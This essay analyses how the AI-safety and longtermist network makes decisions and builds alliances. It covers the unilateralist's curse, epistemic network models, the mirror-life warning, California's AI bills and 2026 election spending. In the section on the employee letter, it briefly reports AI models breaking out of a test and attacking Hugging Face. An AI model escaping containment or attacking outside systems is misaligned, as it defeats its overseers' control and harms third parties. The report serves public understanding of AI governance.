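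Founders Pledge, which funds the meetings, hopes they will help officials notice signs of a crisis abroad and drop ideas that another government would never accept, but that is not evidence that they do. The Academies seem a sensible host because they have advised governments of both parties and could keep the forum going after an election. The Conclave can't order an organiser to cancel a duplicate dialogue, but the funders who attend can stop paying for it.

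### Who can bind whom

Usually nobody can make every member of a network follow a shared decision. A director can give orders to her own staff but not to another think tank. A charity's trustees have a legal duty to pursue its purposes, so they can't simply hand their decisions to a meeting of leaders. A funder can attach conditions to a grant, which matters most to a group that depends on one funder, but it can't do this to a group it doesn't support.

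Members rely mostly on reputation to restrain one another. A group that leaks a confidential draft will probably receive fewer drafts afterwards. This deters people who want to stay on good terms with the others, but does little to stop someone who is sure the others are wrong and thinks millions of lives are at stake.

### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the group takes it too often, because the most optimistic actor decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

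Suppose five biosecurity groups each know of the same weakness in the screening of DNA orders. Any of them could publish it in the hope that companies will fix it, though criminals might exploit it first. On balance, publication would do harm, with a true value of −1, but nobody can observe this value. Each group's estimate is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

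A group wrongly favours publication if its error is greater than 1, which happens with probability 0.16. It holds back with probability 0.84, so the chance that at least one of the five publishes is:

1 − 0.84⁵ = 1 − 0.42 = 0.58

Each group is right 84% of the time, but the five together are more likely than not to make the mistake. The chance of the mistake would be 29% with two groups and 82% with ten. The harm comes from a rule that lets the highest of five estimates decide, even though nobody in the example is selfish and the groups are not too optimistic on average. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overrates an item tends to win it and pay too much.

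Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If the five groups put publication to a majority vote, at least three of them would have to make the same mistake:

10 × 0.16³ × 0.84² + 5 × 0.16⁴ × 0.84 + 0.16⁵ ≈ 0.03

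Giving every member a veto makes it harder for one group to take a harmful step alone, but it can also block good steps. Suppose five groups are considering a joint submission to a United Nations negotiation. Its true value is +1, and it goes ahead only if all five agree. If each group independently has a 0.16 probability of wrongly objecting, the submission is blocked 58% of the time. Deciding by majority vote would reduce that risk to about 3%. Permanent members of the UN Security Council can block a useful resolution with their vetoes in the same way, even if they are sincere.

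A veto still makes sense for some decisions. Compared with a vote, it would cut the chance of taking a harmful step from 3% to about 0.01%, but raise the chance of missing a good one from 3% to 58%. If good and harmful proposals were equally common, the group should prefer a veto only if it considered a harmful step at least about 18 times as bad as a missed good one. That might be true of publishing instructions for a dangerous pathogen, but not of sending a joint letter about a department's budget.

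### Deciding without a vote

Groups often can't vote, because members don't know who else has the same information or because describing the question would reveal a secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each actor should then imagine that her estimate of the action's value is the highest, and ask what she would think of it if everyone else had decided against acting. In practice, this means she should require a higher expected value before she acts.

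In one worked case, the values of possible steps vary around zero as widely as the actors' errors in estimating them. The best threshold for acting is an estimated value of 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four. If a step's true value is −1, four actors who act on any positive estimate will take it about 50% of the time, but a threshold of 1 reduces this to 9%. A step worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. The higher threshold rarely blocks a step this good because only one of the four actors has to clear it. But each actor needs to know roughly how many others there are and trust that they are using the same rule.

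*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that actors who properly allow for the unilateralist's curse can avoid most of the damage, so people are wrong to treat it as a flaw in any group whose members can act alone. This seems right, though it doesn't help much with people who have never heard of the problem.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider letting one person, chosen by an arbitrary rule, make the decision. If only the tallest of the five may publish, the risk falls to 16%. Deferring to an existing regulator can help for the same reason, even if the regulator is no wiser than anyone else. National regulators help less when a step affects the whole world, because the most permissive country then decides.

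Voting raises the question of who should have a vote. Limiting the vote to everyone able to take the step, the obvious electorate, leaves out people who could have acquired the ability but chose not to because they thought the step was dangerous. It also leaves out most of the people who would suffer from a mistake.

One objection to this caution comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another online reply, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede their principle might have done badly in the past. They answer that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons.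 *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may still conform enough by instinct to cancel out the curse.

The EA Forum's entry on the unilateralist's curse recommends group procedures, discussion before acting, or a norm of deferring to other members. Deferring could do harm in a network where people already have reasons to keep quiet, such as a shared funder. Nobody has measured whether longtermists act alone too often or too seldom. The argument for restraint is strongest for steps that are hard to reverse, such as publishing dangerous information, and weaker for a policy paper that its authors can correct.

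### When members make the same mistake

The calculations so far assume the five groups' errors are independent. Members of a real network read the same forums, studied at the same few universities and comment on each other's drafts, so their errors are probably correlated. The table shows the chance that five groups take a step worth −1 under different rules. A correlation of 0.5 means that half the variation in each group's error comes from something all five share.

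| Rule | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one group may act | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| One chosen group decides | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| Average of all five estimates | 1% | 10% | 16% |

Correlated errors make unilateral action less dangerous, because a group is less likely to be the only optimist. They also make voting much less useful. If all five groups make exactly the same error, no voting rule can improve on a single group's judgement. The figures for a veto on a good step are the same as in the first row, so correlation also makes a mistaken veto less likely.

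Five signatures from groups with the same training and sources are weaker evidence than they look. One well-informed outsider may improve a network's decisions more than several additional members who think alike. Discussion lets people pool what they know, which makes each estimate more accurate, but it can also spread one person's mistake to everyone.

Mistakes can spread even among people who reason well. Zollman describes a game in which people take turns to draw three marbles from a bag and announce whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Suppose the first three players all say red, and the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red. The first player must have drawn at least two reds, so the fourth sensibly says red as well. Everyone after her does the same, so their draws add nothing to what the group knows. Laboratory experiments have largely confirmed that groups waste information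 in this way.

Donors could easily make the same mistake if each treats earlier donors' grants as a sign of quality. To guard against this, each person can write down an estimate before hearing anyone else's. The leaders at a private meeting could do this in a few minutes.

### Whether researchers can talk too much

The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in 2007, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, that scientists as a group are sometimes more reliable when they know less about each other's results. Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain his model with doctors who have to choose between two drugs. The old drug works 50% of the time. The new one really works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors think the figure could equally be 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better,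 and then every round goes as follows:

1. The doctor uses whichever drug she thinks is better, 1,000 times.
2. She looks at her own results and those of the doctors she is connected to.
3. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

The old drug's success rate is already known, so doctors learn only from trials of the new drug. If every doctor wrongly goes back to the old drug, no new evidence will come in to correct the mistake.

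Zollman compared groups in which every doctor saw everyone's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each doctor saw only her two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but settled on the worse drug more often, because an unlucky run of results with the new drug can make everyone abandon it at once. In a ring, only a few doctors see the bad run, and the rest keep testing the drug until better results reach their neighbours. In a later paper, Zollman found that strong initial opinions could have the same benefit, because people who are slow to change their minds keep both options under test.

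Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with many more settings, at least 10,000 times each. The ring's advantage appeared only when the problem was hard, which in the model means few researchers, small batches of data or two options of nearly equal quality. With ten doctors and the original batch size, the advantage fell below two percentage points once the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

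The ring was also very slow. With 100 doctors and the original drugs, the fully connected group found the better drug in 99.12% of runs, in 20 rounds on average. The ring always found it but took 1,977 rounds. A government that has to regulate a new technology within a few years couldn't wait that long to gain less than one percentage point of accuracy.

Research on catastrophic risks has few specialists and little data, which are some of the features that make a problem hard. But unlike the doctors in the model, who can see whether their patients recover, researchers can't run repeated trials of human extinction. The model better fits smaller questions whose answers researchers can test, such as which method detects faults in an AI system most reliably.

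Even for hard problems, Rosenstock and colleagues recommend other remedies before isolation. Some researchers can keep working on an unfashionable theory, or the whole field can demand more data before it accepts a result. Both approaches keep alternatives open without hiding evidence from anyone. A funder could help by supporting one or two groups whose approach it doubts. Secrecy also has a drawback that Zollman's original model leaves out. In a related model where some participants try to push the community towards their own view, well-connected groups do better. AI companies, for example, have a commercial interest in how researchers judge the safety of their products.

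In a 2025 survey, Zollman agrees that a diversity of approaches mainly helps with hard problems, and warns that limiting contact can lead to polarisation. In several models, people who trust others with similar beliefs and discount everyone else tend to split into camps.

### The culture of AI safety research

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how people worried about AI risk form and pass on their beliefs. They used the idea of an epistemic culture, meaning the practices by which a field produces knowledge and decides what counts as knowledge. Their method was a qualitative analysis of four places where this happens:

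- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- research papers on AI safety
- prize competitions.

Researchers concluded that several overlapping communities, drawn together by effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, had merged into one community whose recruitment and research support each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on AI risk, and follows the online forums. She then goes to work on language models at a technology company, where she still reads the research posted on those forums. By then she has taken her moral aims, her career advice and much of her evidence from the same community.

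Members also work in universities, companies and policy organisations, which gives the community a continuing voice in public debate. An official who hears the same view from a company researcher and a think tank might think they reached it independently, when both learned it from the same people. This is another example of correlated errors, which are harder to spot from outside the community.

The study is better evidence of how the community holds together than of whether its beliefs are mistaken. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community in detail and did not examine similar ones in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, academic economics. Most fields train newcomers in shared assumptions, but AI safety may be unusual in how much of this training happened outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that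 the field escaped some of academia's faults by building its own institutions, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths.

One of those strengths is independent checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems' goals and behaviour acceptable to people. None cited a replication, an outside audit or any other independent test of its main claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie coded the papers alone, so the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations openly, which helps a careful reader but can't reveal mistakes the authors haven't noticed.

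### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024 an international group of scientists asked their colleagues not to create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. The scientists feared that these organisms could cause unstoppable infections. Any sufficiently skilled laboratory might one day be able to create them alone, so this is a real example of the problem that Bostrom and colleagues describe.

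Scientists had discussed the danger of mirror life informally for decades. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) recounts that some had raised it in *Science* in 1992. But public funders later paid for research in this direction, including a $4 million award in 2019 from the US National Science Foundation to a team that aimed to build mirror cells. According to the World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*, nobody carried out a thorough risk assessment until the technology began to look feasible.

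Some of the people who eventually warned the public about mirror life had worked towards it themselves. The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala was excited by the idea at first, but changed her mind after seeing experimental results. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Make Mirror Life*, an interview with her, describes how she then helped build a coalition for a public warning instead of quietly dropping the work. In Bostrom's terms, people who had given up the ability to create mirror life still had a say in whether it should be created.

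The working group had 38 authors in nine countries, including two Nobel laureates. They came from fields as different as immunology, ecology and planetary science, so they probably shared fewer errors than 38 synthetic biologists would have. But only people willing to sign were included, and scientists who thought the danger exaggerated could decline to join, so the group's agreement doesn't show that the whole field agreed.

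The group published an article in *Science* together with a 299-page technical report. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), the group used the report to ask funders to commit not to support research on mirror life, and to ask scientists to pause it while a wider discussion took place.

Publishing was also risky, because nobody can withdraw an idea once malicious people have read it. The group could have warned the main funders privately instead, but *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a commentary on the article, argues that people can avoid the threat only if it is common knowledge. A private warning would have missed any laboratory the group had not thought of, and a researcher unaware of the danger might have worked towards it in good faith. The authors also expected the technology to be at least ten years away, so a malicious reader could do little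 with the idea in the meantime.

They then tried to widen the discussion. In February 2025, scientists, funders and policymakers met at Asilomar in California. Two of the authors report in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* that nearly 100 people signed a statement there opposing the creation of mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. American microbiologists had agreed in 1974 to pause some research on combining DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until an earlier conference at Asilomar settled guidelines in February 1975.

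A new non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, helped organise further meetings. The Institut Pasteur hosted a conference in Paris in June 2025, and a technical workshop in Manchester followed. The US National Academies began a separate study, which could check the original group's conclusions. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) describes scientists and ethicists meeting congressional staff near the US Capitol in October. The Carnegie Endowment set up a policy working group with members from universities in China, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

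The two authors wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. This is encouraging, but some scientists had abandoned the goal before the warning, and the authors can't know about secret work. Several American funders confirmed that they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life. Britain's main public research funder went less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. A funder's refusal is the closest thing to a binding decision in this case, though a laboratory could still look for money elsewhere.

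By February 2026, UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, but the major scientific bodies had not imposed one. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience said he was disappointed, because he considered a ban on research that leads directly to mirror life a simple request. Scientists disagree much more about earlier research. Some of it could make medicines easier to manufacture but also bring mirror life closer, so people in biotechnology worry that a broad ban would block useful products.

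Fady's centre has listed questions that researchers could answer without making mirror life more feasible, and has grants to support the work. This research would test the original group's judgement better than more signatures would, because the results could show that the group overestimated the danger.

Governments have done less than scientists. RAND's *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* notes that governments had yet to set out any policy response. RAND researchers took experts through scenarios in which someone might build a mirror organism. Many of the experts began by thinking that scientists could regulate themselves, but after the scenarios many judged the existing rules inadequate. United Nations University has proposed a global forum to agree on which research should be off limits. The next large scientific meeting was due to take place at the National University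 of Singapore in autumn 2026.

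## How the network forms alliances with other groups

A few dozen scientists can persuade research funders to stop paying for mirror life, but they can't get Congress to pass a law that a large industry opposes. They have few votes to offer and no members to call legislators' offices. Experts who want such a law look for partners who can provide what they lack. Unions and parents' groups have members, actors attract media coverage, state officials have legal powers, and companies have money.

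These partners have their own aims, so the experts lose some control over the message. A parents' group will talk about chatbots and children, and reporters may then treat a bill on catastrophic risk as a child safety bill. The partners also tend to keep only the provisions of the bill that all of them can accept. Each partner takes on the others' opponents as well, and a think tank that campaigns with an AI company will have to answer for what the company does.

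### What research on coalitions has found

In *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano (2025) reviewed 80 articles and found that shared ideology and the prominence of the issue explain who joins a coalition better than a group's strength does. Strong groups also join coalitions, and the review found mixed support for political scientists' earlier assumption that weak groups form coalitions while strong ones lobby alone.

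Nelson and Yackee (2012) studied coalitions that lobby US federal agencies. Before issuing a rule, an agency publishes a draft, invites public comments, and must consider them. Groups often comment jointly. Earlier studies had found that lobbying in a coalition made no difference to success or was even associated with failure. According to Dodyk (2024), in *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*, Nelson and Yackee found that coalitions did influence rules when their members agreed on a position and some of them could supply technical information. This is encouraging for a network of experts, who can supply that information if they find partners who will agree with them.

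In a later study, *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) analysed jointly signed comments on nearly 350 rules that agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that combined different types of organisation, but did not favour those from bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. It is hard to tell how much of this is influence, because a varied coalition may settle on a moderate request that the agency would have granted anyway.

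Agreement between unlike groups can also mislead officials. In Dodyk's mathematical model, two groups can pay for research on a proposal without having to reveal the results. If they lobby for rival proposals, competition forces them to show what they found. If they unite behind one proposal, they can test it twice and show only a favourable result. With Dodyk's illustrative probabilities, a proposal that passes a single test is 60% likely to be good, while one that passes at least one of two tests is only about 51% likely to be. The official can't tell whether the coalition has hidden a failure. In the model, coalitions hide failures only when the official has no strong alternative. When she has one, they pool their evidence honestly.

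In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) tested whether diverse membership helps coalitions by measuring how far 122 of them got the policy they wanted on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions that united different interests, such as businesses and charities, did significantly better than more uniform ones on issues that many advocates were lobbying about, but worse on issues with little lobbying.

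Junk's explanation is that politicians worry more about a lack of broad support when many groups follow an issue. Competition also gives dissimilar partners a reason to overcome their differences. When few groups follow the issue, the partners still have to spend time negotiating, but their breadth doesn't impress politicians. The coalitions weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

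Her findings fit the cases in this network fairly well. A handful of people got the British government to review its risk assessment method, and support from a union or a film star would probably have added little. Laws on AI attract hundreds of lobbyists, so broad alliances should help more there. Officials can be partners too. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) argue that policymakers respond to who is on each side of an issue overall rather than to any one group's resources, and that recruiting sitting officials as active supporters is a sign of real power in Washington.

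### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three organisations sponsored it, which in California means they helped to develop the bill and campaigned for it. The Center for AI Safety's action fund mainly wanted to prevent catastrophes. Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, were also concerned about who controls AI and who benefits from it. The bill's plan for a public computing cluster offered these two groups something that a pure safety bill would have lacked.

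The bill applied to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, supported it, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, along with several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

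Anthropic offered to support the bill in exchange for changes, and in August Wiener accepted several of them. He dropped a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for lying to it. He also limited the attorney general's power to sue a careless developer before any harm had occurred. With these changes, the network gave up much of the bill's power to prevent harm in advance. In return, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain.

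Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a model was used in a risky setting. Twelve days earlier he had signed two bills that protect performers from unauthorised digital copies, which were what SAG-AFTRA most wanted from him that month. The union had no reason to give up those bills to help its safety allies, and nothing suggests that it could have made such a trade.

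Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended more openness from developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener put all three into a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it that September.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
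| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents |
| Who has the strictest duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Penalties | Could rise with the cost of training the model | Up to $1 million for each violation |
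| Outcome | Vetoed in September 2024 | Signed in September 2025 |

Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored the second bill, this time with the Secure AI Project. An earlier draft would have introduced audits in 2030, but Wiener removed that provision. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

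Leading developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 may not have changed much of what they did at first. But it made abandoning a framework quietly harder than it was under a voluntary promise. A narrower law with the governor's support seems better than a second veto, though the network still lacks the outside checks it wanted in 2024.

### The vote against a moratorium

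In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, prepared a Senate version that tied the ban to federal money for broadband. A very mixed group opposed the ban:

- Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wanted to protect the powers of the states.
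- Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wanted to go on protecting consumers.
- Child safety groups wanted laws on chatbots and harmful images.
- Musicians wanted to keep laws such as Tennessee's, which bars AI copies of a singer's voice.
- AI safety groups, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted states to be able to regulate the most capable models.
- Anthropic wanted a national standard for openness first, and Amodei called the ten-year ban too blunt.

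Few of these people needed to believe in catastrophic risk, and most of their public arguments concerned children, artists and the rights of states. This almost broke up the alliance. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had championed the musicians, agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban that exempted laws protecting children's safety and performers' voices and likenesses. The ban had no similar exemption for laws on catastrophic risk, so the deal could have satisfied several of the network's partners without giving the network anything it wanted.

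Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later, after critics argued that its wording would still weaken the laws she wanted to protect. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

The margin overstates the opposition to the ban. Even Cruz voted for removal because the ban had clearly lost by then, and many of his colleagues probably did so for the same reason. The result is consistent with Junk's finding that diverse coalitions do well on prominent issues. It doesn't show how much the AI safety groups contributed, since the governors and Blackburn might have defeated the ban without them. The effort to block state AI laws continued in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

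### The letter from AI company employees

In July 2026 the network gained allies inside the companies it wanted to regulate. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026) shows that 1,134 people signed on the first day, 267 of them anonymously. The total had risen to 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about the statement a few days later.

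The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Staff at smaller companies such as Thinking Machines also signed, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The statement came from employees, unlike the best-known earlier letter, which came from the Future of Life Institute in 2023 and asked for a pause of at least six months.

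The employees wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Their main worry was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control. They asked for much less than a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said many signatories didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

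Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why AI labs turned to the government. Two companies may both prefer a joint slowdown to a race. But a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rival, and one that carries on while its rival slows down can take the lead. Each therefore has a reason to race whatever it expects the other to do. A promise to slow down doesn't solve this unless each can check that the other is keeping it. Governments might provide the checks and apply the same rules to everyone, including companies in China.

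Employees of frontier AI labs are valuable allies because politicians can't easily dismiss them as ignorant of the technology or hostile to it. OpenAI itself responded favourably to the employees' open letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to help with US government-led work on how to do so.

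But the request had to be vague to attract such broad support. Somebody who wants to halt AI development next month and somebody who never expects to need a halt could both sign the statement. It didn't specify what would trigger a slowdown or who would order one, and it named no bill. The signatories were also self-selected, so the number of signatures doesn't show what share of the companies' staff agreed.

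State legislators soon used the same incidents to argue for binding rules. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called the AI agents' behaviour a "warning shot". The two statements could support each other because the employees had described the danger and the legislators had laws to offer in response.

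### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides of the argument over AI rules were by then trying to influence elections, mainly through super PACs. Opponents of strict rules started first. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes its plan as collecting a very large sum, punishing candidates who favoured regulation it opposed, and rewarding potential allies in both parties. Leading the Future had one arm for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a non-profit that could run advertisements without naming its donors.

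Public First formed on the other side. Its co-founder Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, has also led Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that Open Philanthropy had backed. Anthropic provided half of the $80 million Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Amodei also helped fund the effort. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

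| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Light national rules in place of differing state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Largest known donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
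| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores was the main author of New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, although Public First spent almost twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. He might have lost by more without the help, and voters may have cared about other things. But the race shows that the network's new money couldn't guarantee a win for a legislator who had taken its side.

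Leading the Future's victory also weakened its support among donors. Brockman dropped plans to give it another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected strongly. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. Leading the Future and Public First then mostly stayed out of the general election. An analysis by the Intercept, relayed by HR NEWS, found that the two largest AI networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races.

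Primaries are a reasonable place to spend, because fewer people vote in them and many voters don't know the candidates. Public First spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee in her North Carolina primary (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). She narrowly beat a more progressive challenger. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so the spending may have kept a useful ally in Congress, although the challenger might have supported AI rules too.

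In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had helped write Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with support from Public First. The network thus gained allies in positions of legal authority, which Sabatier and Weible regard as one of a coalition's best resources. Carson called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

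The election results don't establish that Public First's money achieved this. Democrats did well almost everywhere, and Public First did better with its Democrats than with its Republicans, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, and many were angry about data centres. A candidate who promised to restrain AI companies could benefit from that mood without a super PAC's help.

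Leading the Future's better record is just as uninformative. A group that backed 40 certain winners and lost all eight of its close races would still have an 83% success rate, and Leading the Future's record is somewhat similar. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* relays WIRED's finding that the group saved most of its money for candidates already expected to win, and that most of its candidates in competitive races lost. Two linked committees spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a strongly Republican state.

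Winning candidates may also disappoint their donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds in Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. A stronger test of the money's influence would check whether legislators changed how they voted on AI after a group supported or threatened them, and whether similar legislators it ignored changed as much. Even this could miss the effect of fear of future spending, since a legislator who drops a bill to avoid being targeted like Bores leaves no vote to count.

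The November results also left opponents with strong ways to block a law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will have 56, so they need at least four Republicans. The president can veto any bill that passes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House with leaders from both parties, which suggests some Republicans remain willing to help.

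They also report a dispute in which keeping bipartisan support may mean accepting a weaker bill. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. It would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't accepted the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. Leading the Future had supported Obernolte in his primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Trahan's stricter bill might pass the House but fail in the Senate.

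### Whether safety rules serve the companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Critics of AI safety laws, including David Sacks when he was President Trump's AI adviser, have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would burden its competitors. Marc Andreessen made a broader version of the charge in 2023, borrowing the economist Bruce Yandle's account of "Baptists and bootleggers". In that account, churches favour a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they believe in it, and illegal sellers favour it because they profit from it.

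A large company could plausibly welcome a safety law even if it gained nothing else, because the law would make it harder for smaller rivals to catch up. If the law costs every covered company $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.01% for one with $50 billion.

The network also has close financial ties to Anthropic, which funds the network's political allies. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the network's largest funders, have both invested in the company, and Tallinn led its first large investment round in 2021. Both men may sincerely fear AI, but a legislator who hears from Anthropic and from a think tank in the network shouldn't assume that the two are fully independent.

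The companies' positions on actual bills are better evidence than their possible motives:

| Company or investor | SB 1047 | Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed the ban | Endorsed the bill |
| OpenAI | Opposed the bill | Wanted national rules to replace state ones | Wanted federal or European compliance to count |
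| Google and Meta | Opposed the bill | Reportedly lobbied for the ban | Did not endorse it; industry trade groups opposed it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed the bill | Supported a national standard over state laws | Criticised state regulation |

The simple version of the regulatory capture charge, that SB 1047 and SB 53 mainly protected large companies, fits the record badly. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and none of them campaigned for SB 53. The bills' thresholds also spared most small companies.

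The narrower charge that SB 53 favoured Anthropic over its rivals is harder to dismiss. Anthropic had already published a safety framework, so the law required little of it that was new and might have cost a less prepared rival more. But its behaviour over SB 1047 doesn't look like an attempt to keep competitors out, because it asked for a lighter law when heavy paperwork would have served that aim better. It looks more like a regulated company's ordinary wish to avoid lawsuits, which is also self-interested and which weakened the bill.

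Anthropic's commercial interest is more obvious in other disputes. Willison noted that it did not sign a July 2026 open letter supporting open-weights models, which anyone can download and modify. Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's output. He gave security reasons, and Anthropic says it has never sought a ban on open-weights models, but limits on distillation would also protect its product from cheap imitation. A joint slowdown could similarly benefit whichever company is ahead when it starts, though Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement when Meta was not ahead.

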